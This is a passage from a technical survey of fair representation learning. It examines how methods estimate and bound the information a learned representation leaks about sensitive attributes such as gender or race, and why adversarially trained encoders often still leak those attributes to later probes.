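Kernel measures avoid estimating I(z;c). *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022) instead changes z so that I(z;c) can be calculated, by making one layer of the network binary and random. Each unit in that layer computes a number θ between 0 and 1 from the record, then outputs 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise.

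The information in a single unit is then easy to compute. The average of θ over everyone gives the unit's overall probability of being 1, and the averages within each group give its probabilities given c. The information is

I(z_i;c) = H(z_i) − H(z_i|c)

where both entropies come from the formula for a coin. If the averages are 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, and the groups are equal in size, the unit reveals 0.029 bits, as in the bank example. Sampling error is the only source of inaccuracy, and the calculation needs neither an adversary nor a decoder.

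For a representation with many units, one version of the method, BinaryBernoulli, adds up the information each unit carries about c and minimises the total. Cerrato and colleagues give a proof that this total is never smaller than I(z;c), but XOR is a counterexample. If two units are independent fair bits and c is 1 only when they differ, each unit alone carries no information about c, so the total is zero, but the two together determine c, so I(z;c) is 1 bit. The proof assumes that a certain difference between two measures of correlation is never negative, and in this example it is −1 bit. The penalty removes the information about c in individual units but may miss information they carry only in combination.

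The other version, BinaryMI, counts how often each complete pattern of bits occurs in each group. This takes combinations into account, but a layer of m units has 2^m possible patterns. Ten units give 1,024 patterns, and 50 give about 10¹⁵. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples needed grows exponentially, and suggest keeping the layer small. Yet the best settings they list for Adult have hidden layers of 50 units and batches of 228 people. If the binary layer was that wide, then unless most units hardly varied, almost everyone in a batch would have a unique pattern. Judging by the counts, z would then appear to reveal c completely, whatever the encoder did. The penalty weight they chose for Adult was only 0.01, so much of the benefit there may have come from the restriction to random bits rather than from the penalty.

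They compared both versions with the Variational Fair Autoencoder and an adversarial classifier on Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset. COMPAS contains criminal records, with ethnicity as c. BinaryMI had the best balance of accuracy and fairness on Adult and COMPAS. BinaryBernoulli was easier to control. On COMPAS, the correlation between its penalty weight and the fairness of its decisions was 0.92, against −0.17 for the Variational Fair Autoencoder, while changes in the adversary's weight had unpredictable effects.

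In a further experiment, c was the background colour of handwritten digits. Each digit was assigned a colour, which appeared in 99.5% of its training images, but in the test images the colours were random. An ordinary network recognised 72.1% of the test digits, BinaryMI 89.1% and BinaryBernoulli 90.6%, about the same as the best earlier method at 90.4%. When 99% of the training images had the assigned colour, BinaryBernoulli reached 96.0%, but BinaryMI reached only 88.5%, slightly below the ordinary network's 89.1%. BinaryMI, which measures the whole layer, was less effective here than BinaryBernoulli, which measures each unit separately, even though only BinaryMI could in principle detect combinations of units.

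## Whether the training objective bounds the true information

To guarantee that z reveals at most 0.05 bits about gender, a regulator needs a computable upper bound on I(z;c) that is no greater than 0.05 bits. An adversary's estimate of the leakage is instead a lower bound. It falls short of I(z;c) by the average divergence from the true probabilities q(c|z) to the adversary's r(c|z). This divergence is unknown and may be as large as I(z;c) itself, so an estimate of zero is compatible with any amount of leakage.

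Gupta and colleagues call this a fundamental problem because training always has to restrict the adversary to some set of classifiers, and the shortfall can then be arbitrarily large. Most methods don't find the best classifier even within that set, since they update the adversary for only one or a few steps between encoder updates.

### An adversary that finds nothing

Let z be a single number drawn uniformly from −2 to 2, and let c be 1 when |z| exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. Then c is 1 half the time, so H(c) is 1 bit. Because z determines c, I(z;c) is also 1 bit, the maximum for a binary attribute.

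If the adversary is a logistic regression, it gives c = 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−az − b)). Swapping z and −z leaves the data unchanged, so the slopes a and −a have the same loss. Because the loss is convex, a slope of zero is at least as good as either. The best adversary therefore ignores z and gives everyone a probability of 50%. Its loss is 1 bit and its estimate of the leakage is zero. The gradient it passes back to the encoder is proportional to a, so the gradient is also zero, and the adversary does nothing to change an encoder that reveals c completely.

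If the logistic regression also receives z² as an input, its estimate rises from zero to 1 bit, because c depends only on whether z² exceeds 1. Even without z², a bank that lends whenever z is above 1 would accept half of the people with c = 1 and nobody else, a parity gap of 50 points.

A low adversary score is ambiguous, but a high one is still good evidence of leakage. If a classifier can predict c from z well for new people, z certainly reveals c.

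### What the direct bound certifies

Moyer and colleagues give an upper bound on I(z;c), as a guarantee requires, but its value is unknown because H(x|c), a constant it subtracts, is unknown. Suppose training reduces the sum of the other two terms, compression and reconstruction error, from 60 bits to 45. If H(x|c) is 45 bits, the bound is zero, so there is no leakage. If H(x|c) is 40 bits, the bound is 5 bits, which rules out nothing, since a binary attribute carries at most 1 bit. A falling bound also does not prove that leakage has fallen, because a better decoder lowers the bound without changing z.

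The bound is also a difference of two large quantities, I(z;x) and I(z;x|c). Suppose z holds 20 bits about the record, of which 0.03 concern gender. Overestimating I(z;x) by 1% adds 0.2 bits, nearly seven times the leakage, and overestimating it by 5% adds a whole bit. The method bounds I(z;x) from above and I(z;x|c) from below, so such errors keep the bound valid, but they can easily make it useless. In *CLUB*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) object to the common practice of bounding I(z;x) with a fixed Gaussian prior because the assumption is too strong and makes the estimate far too high.

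Gupta and colleagues' contrastive version doesn't contain H(x|c). If its two terms have equal weight, everything in it can be estimated and its expected value is an upper bound on I(z;c). But with 64 candidates the matching task can measure at most 6 bits, so if z holds 10 bits about the record, the bound on leakage cannot fall below 4 bits. Measuring 10 bits takes at least 1,024 candidates from the same group, and measuring 20 bits takes about a million. The method can therefore guarantee low leakage only for representations that keep little information about people.

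### Neural lower bounds

Other estimators of mutual information need neither a decoder nor a matching task. The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network T(z,c), called the critic, to maximise

E[T(z,c)] − log E[exp T(z,c̃)]

The expectation on the left is over real pairs (z, c). In the other, c̃ is the attribute of a different, randomly chosen person, which in practice means shuffling the attributes within a batch. The result is at most I(z;c) for any critic T, and equals it when T is the logarithm of p(z,c) / (p(z)p(c)).

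Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, add MINE's estimate of mutual information to the task loss to avoid adversarial training. They argue that the critic measures information instead of competing with the encoder, so they can train it to convergence before each encoder update without making the gradients vanish. They updated the critic 80 times per encoder update in an experiment with digits and 40 times in one with faces.

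Yet the encoder still minimises a lower bound that another network maximises, and for a discrete c this bound is no tighter than the one from an adversarial classifier. Any classifier r(c|z) yields the critic T = log[r(c|z)/p(c)], for which the logarithm on the right of the formula is zero, so MINE's estimate equals the classifier's. Conversely, rescaling p(c) exp T(z,c) so that it sums to one over the values of c turns any critic into a classifier. This classifier's estimate is at least as high as the critic's, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. In the |z| example, a critic that is linear in z for each value of c becomes a logistic regression, so MINE's estimate would also be zero.

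The argument about gradients relies on mutual information having no upper limit, which is not true when c is binary. It applies better to the digit experiment, where c was a colour encoded in 24 bits. Each digit had a typical colour in the training images, but the test images had random colours. With the least colour variation in training, test accuracy was 47.6% without a penalty, 81.8% with an earlier adversarial method and 86.4% with MINE. With the most variation, the figures were 87.0%, 95.5% and 98.2%. On photographs of faces, the adversarial method and MINE performed about equally. On the German dataset, averaged over ten random splits, MINE reduced the gap in true positive rates between younger and older customers to 0.05, the same gap as a classifier trained under an explicit fairness constraint. MINE's accuracy was 72%, compared with 73% for that classifier.

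These results suggest that training the inner network for longer helps, which supports using better adversaries as much as it supports using MINE. The method also needed some of the same precautions as adversarial training. Ragonesi and colleagues recommend large batches, a low-dimensional z and limits on gradient size, and they found that training became less stable as they raised λ.

Kang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *INFOFAIR*, decided against MINE because it requires a well-trained estimator in every epoch, and because poor starting weights can lead the min-max problem to a bad solution. They start from an exact identity for the prediction ŷ:

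I(ŷ;c) = H(c) + E[log r(c|ŷ)] + E[log (q(c|ŷ) / r(c|ŷ))]

The last term is the adversary's shortfall, so adding it back removes the error. But this term contains the unknown q(c|ŷ), so the method has to estimate the ratio by testing how easily real attributes can be distinguished from ones drawn from r. The penalty is only as accurate as this estimate.

### An upper bound that needs an accurate model

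Cheng and colleagues designed CLUB, the Contrastive Log-ratio Upper Bound, specifically for minimising mutual information. Applied to z and c, it is

E[log q(c|z)] − E[log q(c̃|z)]

where c̃ is again the attribute of a random other person. With the true q(c|z), CLUB is never smaller than I(z;c). The proof uses the same inequality: for each value of c̃, the average of log q(c̃|z) over people is at most log p(c̃).

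In practice q(c|z) is unknown, so a classifier r(c|z) replaces it, and CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Cheng and colleagues prove that it still lies above I(z;c) if r fits the real pairs at least as well as the shuffled ones, as measured by KL divergence. Otherwise it may fall below I(z;c), but by no more than the average divergence from q(c|z) to r(c|z), which is the same unknown quantity as the adversary's shortfall.

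The bank example from earlier, where the true leakage is 0.029 bits and the likelier group has a probability of 60%, shows how much the two estimates depend on the classifier:

| Probability the classifier gives to the likelier group | Adversary's estimate (bits) | CLUB (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 60% (correct) | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 70% | −0.004 | 0.122 |

With the correct classifier, CLUB is twice the true value. At 55% it is almost exact, and with any weaker classifier it is too low. In the |z| example, logistic regression gives a CLUB estimate of zero, although z fully determines the attribute. A perfect classifier gives infinity, because it assigns zero probability to half of the shuffled attributes.

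CLUB is a true upper bound on I(z;x) because the encoder supplies the conditional distribution q(z|x). For z and x, CLUB is the average of KL[q(z|x) ‖ q(z|x′)] over pairs of people, which is the pairwise average that Moyer and colleagues use for compression. The direct penalty therefore already contains a valid CLUB term, though this term bounds the total information about the record.

### Counting discrete outputs

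If the output has only a few possible values, a program can estimate the mutual information by counting. *MIFair* does this for a classifier's prediction ŷ. For each group in a batch, it averages the predicted probabilities, uses the averages to fill in a table of joint frequencies, and computes I(ŷ;c) from the table. *MIFair* uses this method instead of adversarial estimates or MINE because it takes less computation and avoids the underestimation and instability of lower bounds. The method also handles combinations of attributes easily. In the Adult dataset, sex, race and relationship status define eight groups, so the table for two possible predictions has 16 cells.

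The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true information. When ŷ and c are independent, the true information is zero and the estimate can err only upwards, because it counts chance differences between the groups in a batch as information. Each batch must therefore contain enough people from every group. Results on Adult were weaker when the criterion was equal true positive rates, which are calculated only from the high earners, about a quarter of the records. In recognising hair colour in photographs, the strongest penalty reduced the estimated information by 96%, while accuracy fell by 9.1%.

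Averaging probabilities can also hide a large difference in decisions. Suppose everyone in one group has a predicted probability of 0.51 and everyone in the other has 0.49. If the groups are the same size, the estimated mutual information is only about 0.0003 bits. But a bank that lends whenever the probability is above one half would accept everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Even an exact value of I(ŷ;c) covers only one prediction. By the data processing inequality it is at most I(z;c), so a small value doesn't limit how much another user could learn about c from z.

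*FairEnc* extends counting from predictions to the representation. It learns a dictionary of 64 code vectors and describes each image's representation by 64 weights, which sum to one and are larger for closer codes. It averages these weights over a batch of 32 images, overall and within each group, and uses the averages as the frequencies. Equal averages can again hide differences between individuals, and the count misses anything in the representation that the weights leave out. Some of the group averages also depend on very few people, because the 32 images are divided among several groups.

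The paper compares this estimator with CLUB on glaucoma detection. The gaps below are in percentage points, averaged over race, gender, ethnicity and language, with standard deviations over three training runs. AUC is the probability, in percent, that the model ranks a random patient with glaucoma above a random patient without it.

| Information penalty | Parity gap | Equalised odds gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
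| None | 7.02 ± 2.34 | 14.06 ± 2.69 | 74.97 ± 0.80 |
| CLUB | 8.20 ± 4.00 | 11.83 ± 6.49 | 73.08 ± 1.22 |
| Counting codes | 5.14 ± 1.24 | 8.72 ± 2.42 | 73.98 ± 3.00 |

Counting codes had the smallest gaps, but three runs with standard deviations this large are weak evidence for a difference of 3 points. The result also depends heavily on the weight of the counting penalty. Halving it from the chosen value of 1 raised the parity gap from 5.14 to 10.68, a larger change than switching to CLUB. The comparison measures the fairness of decisions, not the information left in z, so it cannot show which estimator is more accurate. All three versions also include an adversary.

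### How large can a reliable lower bound be?

Even with unlimited computing power, samples can reliably establish only modest lower bounds on mutual information. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) consider any method that computes such a bound from N samples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that if N is at least 50, the bound it reports is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%.

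They prove a related limit, for the KL divergence between distributions p and q, by mixing a small share 1/N of p into q. The divergence from p to this mixture is at most ln N. But N samples from the mixture have at least a one in four chance of containing nothing from p's share, in which case they look like samples from q. A method that must be right about the mixture therefore cannot reliably report more than ln N for q, even if the divergence from p to q is enormous. The original paper on MINE claimed that far fewer samples were enough for an accurate estimate, but McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misapplied inequality in the proof. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, state the limit in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the mutual information for a lower bound to be reliable.

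This ceiling hardly matters for a binary c, because I(z;c) is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the ceiling for the roughly 30,000 training records of Adult is about 26 nats. Even with 18 groups, I(z;c) is at most 2.9 nats. Logistic regression gives an estimate of zero in the |z| example because of the choice of classifier, so more samples would not help.

The limit does affect the direct methods, because they subtract a lower bound on I(z;x|c), which is never larger than I(z;x) and so is subject to the same limit. If z holds 40 nats about the record, no method that works for every distribution can reliably confirm more than 26 of them from 30,000 records. The bound on leakage would then be at least 14 nats, about 20 times the most that a binary attribute could leak. Knowing the encoder does not remove this problem in general, because an encoder that copies a discrete record exactly has I(z;x)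 = H(x), and McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit for entropy. That limit also applies to the missing constant H(x|c). For photographs, this constant could be thousands of bits, and samples alone could confirm only a few dozen of them.

Assumptions about the distribution may allow larger bounds. McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee instead. They estimate two entropies separately, each from the log loss of a trained model, and subtract one from the other. The result may be too high or too low, but it was more accurate than lower bounds in their experiments on artificial data. For the direct penalty, this would mean training another decoder that receives only c and using its reconstruction error as an estimate of H(x|c). The estimate would tend to be too high, so subtracting it would no longer give an upper bound on leakage.

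Samples of z and c alone cannot provide a useful upper bound on I(z;c) either. Suppose the range of z is divided into a trillion tiny intervals, and a coin toss fixes the value of c in each. Then z determines c, so I(z;c) is 1 bit. But 30,000 people would almost certainly fall into 30,000 different intervals, and their attributes would look like independent coin tosses. A guarantee must therefore use other information, such as the encoder's known noise. However, nobody could use this z to discriminate without the list of coin tosses.

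### Information that users can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of predictors available to the user. Let H_V(c|z) be the lowest expected log loss that any predictor in V can reach with z, and H_V(c) the lowest without it. The usable information is

I_V(z→c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c|z)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that any two representations that can be converted into each other are then equally informative. With a smaller V, the usable information can be much less than the mutual information. An encrypted message holds as much information as the original text, but a reader without the key cannot use any of it. Decryption creates usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for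 it. In the |z| example, the information usable by logistic regression is zero before squaring z and 1 bit afterwards.

This helps answer the objection that adversaries provide only a lower bound. An adversary trained to its optimum measures exactly the information that classifiers of its kind can use. If the real users of z are limited in the same way, this may be the information that matters, and the rest is harmless in practice.

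Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error from N samples is at most

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

where R measures how flexible the predictors are and B limits the size of their log probabilities. If no predictor ever gives a probability below 1%, then B is 4.6 nats. With 30,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the square-root term alone contributes 0.13 nats, or 0.19 bits. This is a real guarantee, and a larger sample would tighten it, but it is still too loose to certify a leakage of 0.05 bits.

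The reply holds if, for every decision rule that a user might apply to z, V contains the predictor that guesses c from the resulting decision. Then I(ŷ;c) is at most I_V(z→c), so a small I_V(z→c) protects against all those rules. Logistic regression doesn't satisfy this condition even for simple linear rules. In the |z| example, if a bank lends whenever z is above 1, its decisions reveal 0.31 bits about c, although the usable information is zero. The adversary must therefore be able to reproduce a sharp threshold and any preprocessing that users apply, and training must find the best adversary in V.

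A regulator who dictates which software the bank runs could meet this condition. It is also plausible for an indifferent vendor who fits a standard model and doesn't try to recover c, but much less so for an adversarial vendor, who can choose a predictor after studying the encoder. Cryptographers similarly assume limited computing power, but their assumption covers every feasible algorithm, whereas a training adversary represents only one architecture. Xu and colleagues tested how far protection extends beyond that architecture by training representations of the Adult, German and Heritage Health datasets against one family of neural networks and attacking them with others. The other families usually extracted more information about c than the one used in training.

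## Whether the attribute is removed or only hidden from the training adversary

In several experiments, a new probe recovered c from representations from which the adversary had failed to predict it during training, even though the probe had the same design as the adversary or a simpler one. *PASS* (2025) calls this a probing attack.

### An adversary at chance and a probe that succeeds

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained recurrent encoders on tweets. The label y was either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attribute c was race, gender or age, with dialect as a proxy for race. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units and used gradient reversal. Each dataset had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 for evaluation, balanced so that a guess would be right half the time for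 both y and c. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a probe with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets.

| Label and attribute | Probe accuracy on c, no adversary | Probe accuracy on c, with adversary | Accuracy on y, no adversary | Accuracy on y, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
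| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

The adversary's own accuracy was between about 49% and 54% in all four cases. Adversarial training had removed some information about race but very little about gender or age. The remaining leakage could lead to unequal decisions. With groups of equal size, decisions based on the probe's guesses would have a parity gap of 12 points at 56.0% probe accuracy and 26 points at 63.1%.

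Two checks ruled out the possibility that the encoder had hidden c only in the tweets it was trained on. Probes trained on 90% of those tweets predicted c for the other 10% with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy. Accuracy would have been near 50% if the encoder had overfit in this way. On 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed, the race probe in the sentiment task reached 59.7% accuracy, higher than before.

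Rare words may explain part of the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times and looked for tweets where at least nine of the ten probes correctly predicted the author's race. These tweets contained rarer words than the tweets on which the probes split evenly. A rare word appears in few training steps, so the encoder has few chances to remove the word's link with one group.

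### Stronger and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units, adversarial weights λ from 0.5 to 5, and two to five adversaries at once. The probe always had 300 units. The table gives its accuracy on c, with the lowest figure for each remedy:

| Adversary | Race (sentiment task) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
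| Best larger network | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Best other value of λ | 56.8% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, since the second and third rows report the best of several runs. No remedy was best for all three attributes. With an adversary of 5,000 units, the probe predicted age more accurately (60.2%) than without any adversary. At λ = 5 the encoder no longer learned sentiment, and with ten adversaries it could not learn the main task. Combining the remedies did not help, and neither did adding hidden layers to the adversary or periodically resetting its weights.

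The remedies were even less reliable when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data. The probe predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Larger adversaries raised the accuracy to between 63.8% and 69.4%, two adversaries raised it to 70.8%, and five lowered it to 58.6%. Han and colleagues' diverse adversaries also left race easy to predict.

### Does the leakage carry over to new people?

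The gender and age labels came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each, so a probe could have learned peculiarities of this sample. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tested the probes on tweets from other sources, blogs, hotel reviews and other social media.

The gender probe was 53.7% accurate on held-out tweets from the original collection, but only 48.3% to 52.6% on five other datasets. The age probe fell from 53.5% to about 50% on two other datasets, though it reached 55.1% on blogs. Results were similar for encoders trained without an adversary, whose age probe was 67.9% accurate on the original collection and at most 51.0% elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on correlations specific to one sample, and that these correlations would not bias decisions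 about new people.

This weakens the evidence for gender and age. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the probe had succeeded on many unseen tweets, although these came from the same collection. They also tested only whether a probe trained on one sample works on another. A probe trained on blogs might find different traces of gender in the same z, so poor transfer does not show that z is independent of gender among bloggers.

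### The encoder moves faster than the adversary can follow

The probe and the adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments had the same architecture, so lack of capacity cannot explain the results. The adversary has to learn from a representation that changes at every step, whereas the probe learns from a fixed one.

Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, froze the encoder partway to test whether the attribute was removed or only hidden from the adversary. Their network predicted from an image whether a tower of blocks would fall. The attribute to hide was local stability, meaning whether every block would stay on the one below if nothing were on top of it. In the training images, local stability always matched the stability of the whole tower. The network relied on this cue and was only 66% accurate on towers where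 the two differed. Training against an adversary that predicted local stability raised accuracy on these towers to 88%.

After 120 epochs of adversarial training, Fuchs and colleagues froze the main network and continued to train the adversary. The adversary's accuracy recovered to the level it reached on a network trained without adversarial pressure. They conclude that the encoder had kept the information but made it harder to use by constantly changing the representation. The part of the network that predicted whether the tower would fall also received this changing representation, which may be why it came to rely less on local stability.

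The earlier example with two people shows how such a chase can continue forever. Let z be w for the member of group 1 and −w for the member of group 0. The adversary again gives group 1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−az)), so it guesses both people correctly when a and w have the same sign and both wrongly when the signs differ. Suppose both networks use gradient reversal with λ = 1, equal learning rates and very small steps. Then

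rate of change of a = wp

rate of change of w = −ap

where p = 1/(1 + exp(aw)) is the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong group. The sum a² + w² never changes, because the two effects on it cancel. The pair (a, w) therefore travels around a circle and never settles at the centre:

| Quarter of the circle | w | a | Adversary | New probe on a frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | positive | positive | right | right |
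| Second | negative | positive | wrong | right |
| Third | negative | negative | right | right |
| Fourth | positive | negative | wrong | right |

If the circle is small, the four quarters take about equally long, so the adversary is right about half the time, as if it were guessing. But z hides c only at the two instants in each lap when w is zero. At any other moment, someone who froze the encoder could read c from the sign of z.

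*Domain Adversarial Training* (2022) proves that training with gradient reversal is not equivalent to gradient descent on a single loss. It also gives a sufficient condition for the networks to settle at an equilibrium, which is that the eigenvalues of a matrix of derivatives all have positive real parts. In the example, the real parts are zero at a = w = 0, so the condition is not met.

Updating the adversary more often may not remove the attribute. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding sex, tissue, sequencing platform and the study each sample came from. They updated the adversary five times and the encoder twice at each training step. The adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true attributes, as intended,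 but a logistic regression trained afterwards still predicted the attributes better than chance, as estimated by shuffling the labels. This leakage mostly fell as they increased the adversary's weight, though not steadily, and it did not disappear.

The probe was simpler than the adversary here, so capacity is again an unlikely explanation. However, the changing representation may not be the only cause. Where tissue or study is correlated with age, an encoder that predicts age well has to keep some information about them. Paul and colleagues also saved the version of each encoder that predicted age with the lowest error, which may not be the version that leaked the least information about tissue or study.

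### Information hidden by scale

Gupta and colleagues found that simple preprocessing could expose an attribute that adversarial training had hidden. They tested two adversarial methods with deterministic encoders on Adult: MaxEnt-ARL, which is entropy-based, and Adversarial Forgetting, which uses a learned mask to discard information. A network with the adversary's architecture could not predict gender from the raw z. After they shifted and scaled each coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same kind of network predicted gender easily.

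This scaling is reversible, so it adds no information about gender. It is also a routine step before fitting a classifier, and a bank might apply it without meaning to discriminate. Some of these representations led to larger parity gaps than a network trained on the original data with no regard to fairness.

A very small difference between the groups could produce this result. Suppose z is 0.001 for group 1 and −0.001 for group 0. To give each person's true group a probability of 73%, a logistic regression needs a slope of 1,000, but only 1 after scaling z to ±1. The gradient on the slope is also 1,000 times smaller before scaling. With ordinary gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, reaching the required slope takes at least 20 million steps before scaling but could take as few as about 20 afterward. An encoder can therefore weaken the adversary by shrinking the informative part of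 z without removing it.

Scale is probably not the whole explanation. Gupta and colleagues also trained MaxEnt-ARL against an adversary with batch normalisation, which rescales its inputs in a similar way, and the result hardly changed. Infrequent training of the adversary was not always the cause either, since Adversarial Forgetting updated its adversary ten times for every update of the other networks.

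A more thorough probe can also remove a method's apparent advantage. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) tests encoders that prepare images for transmission. On celebrity photographs, MaxEnt-ARL initially had a leakage score of 0.552, against 0.564 for an encoder with no protection. A larger probe, trained for ten times as many epochs and with the best of four learning rates, raised the scores to 0.571 and 0.572, leaving almost no difference. The score of the paper's own method, which erases the attribute during training, fell from 0.552 to 0.535. The paper notes that the larger probe can overfit when z contains little signal, so this lower score isn't necessarily a better measure of the leakage. The differences are small and come from three runs per method.

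### Why a one-to-one network removes nothing

The theorem of Cerrato and colleagues gives a more basic reason to expect leakage from deterministic encoders. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function such as tanh or the sigmoid to every coordinate. If every layer maps different inputs to different outputs, then every layer's output z satisfies

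I(z;c) = I(x;c)

To prove this, write the mutual information as

I(x;c) = H(x) + H(c) − H(x,c)

A one-to-one network only relabels the records, so H(z) = H(x) and H(z,c) = H(x,c), and substituting z for x leaves the right-hand side unchanged. This argument suits discrete data, but the data processing inequality gives the same result for continuous data. Since z is a function of x, I(z;c) cannot exceed I(x;c), and since x is also a function of z, I(x;c) cannot exceed I(z;c).

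Training cannot change I(z;c) for such an encoder, whatever the objective. It can only make c harder to extract, for example by moving the representations of people from different groups closer together. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may then predict c less accurately, even though the mutual information is the same.

The condition that every layer is one-to-one is stronger than the paper suggests. The paper states that different records always receive different representations, even if z has fewer dimensions than x, but this is false over the whole space of possible records. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussian variables, and let c be 1 when x₁ exceeds x₂ and 0 otherwise. The record determines c, so I(x;c) is 1 bit. The encoder z = tanh(x₁ + x₂) is deterministic and tanh is one-to-one, but all records with the same sum receive the same z. The sum x₁ + x₂ is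 independent of the difference x₁ − x₂, whose sign determines c, so I(z;c) is zero and the encoder has removed c completely.

Such an encoder is usually one-to-one on a finite dataset. Two different records share a representation only if the weights satisfy an exact equation for that pair, which ordinary training almost never produces, even across the billion or so pairs formed by the 45,222 complete records in Adult. Each z then identifies one record, and anyone with the original table could look up c. But the lookup would not work for new people, and in the Gaussian example a probe trained on any sample would do no better than chance on them. The theorem therefore doesn't predict whether a probe will succeed on new data, so that has to be tested experimentally.

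### Ways to escape the theorem

An encoder can merge records by using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. But Cerrato and colleagues point out that if x has a finite number of possible values, I(z;c) changes only when records merge or separate. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so training can't use it to adjust the encoder.

Rounding also merges records. Computers round every number, and in 32-bit arithmetic the sigmoid of any number above about 17 is exactly 1. Quantisation rounds much more coarsely, for example to a single bit per unit, so many people share the same code.

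Adding noise to the encoder makes different people's representations overlap and keeps I(x;z), the mutual information between the input and its representation, finite. Cerrato and colleagues noted in their 2022 paper on binary codes that I(x;z) is infinite when a deterministic one-to-one encoder receives continuous data. The compression term in Moyer and colleagues' penalty would then be infinite too, so their method needs a noisy encoder.

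The protection depends on how much noise remains. Suppose the groups' average representations differ by half the standard deviation of the noise. The best guess from one draw of z is right 60% of the time. Someone who received 16 independent draws for the same person could average them and be right 84% of the time. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to the part of an image's representation that carries the sensitive attribute, reports that the attribute was easier to recover after averaging several noisy copies or when using a deeper network as the probe. A data producer should therefore release only one draw per person, and should not replace it with the encoder's average output.

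An encoder can also remove the attribute if it receives c as an input. Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in one group and from 2 to 3 in the other. Subtracting 2 from every score in the second group gives both groups the same distribution. Each group's mapping is one-to-one, but people from different groups can now share a value of z. Fair normalizing flows use this idea, with a separate reversible encoder for each group. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found that most well-known methods fail to remove the attribute accurately, and chose these flows for their tabular experiments because they worked. The flows reduced the probes' score from 0.93 to 0.58 on Adult, from 0.77 to 0.52 on a Dutch dataset and from 0.63 to 0.52 on Taiwanese credit data, where 0.5 is chance. However, the encoder needs c for every new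 person.

### Eight methods and an automated search for leaks

Cerrato and colleagues tested how much these differences matter in practice by running eight methods on six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, bank marketing, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because an automated search predicted race from the original records much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

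For each method and dataset, they made 15 random splits into training and test data and tried 100 combinations of settings. They then retrained the best model with the loss

(1 − γ) × task loss + γ × fairness loss

for values of γ from 0 to 1. Finally, they used automated machine learning as the probe. This software tries many kinds of classifier, preprocessing and settings, then keeps the best predictor of c. The study took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 fits of the automated probe.

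| Method | How it discourages leakage | Form of z | Probe accuracy on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryMI | Information computed from bit patterns | Random bits | Near chance at high γ |
| BinaryMI without sampling | The same | Quantised, no noise | Near chance at high γ |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | Discrepancy penalty and conditional decoder | Gaussian noise | Near chance at high γ |
| Moyer and colleagues' autoencoder | Information penalty | Gaussian noise | Near chance at high γ |
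| Adversarial classifier | Adversary with gradient reversal | Deterministic | Well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Discrepancy penalty | Deterministic | Well above chance |
| Normalizing flow | Moves c into one coordinate and sets it to zero | Deterministic | Well above chance |
| Zemel and colleagues' prototypes | Difference in average assignments | Deterministic | Well above chance |

For the deterministic methods, the probe stayed well above chance at many or all values of γ. This group includes the prototype method because the software library Cerrato and colleagues used returns continuous values that don't vary between runs, whereas the original method appears to assign prototypes at random. BinaryMI without sampling also has no randomness, but its coarse rounding was evidently enough to bring the probe close to chance.

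The theorem does not explain all of the leakage. The adversarial classifier used tanh, but a ReLU version, to which the theorem does not apply, also did not consistently remove c. The normalizing flow isn't one-to-one on the whole space either, because it sets a coordinate to zero.

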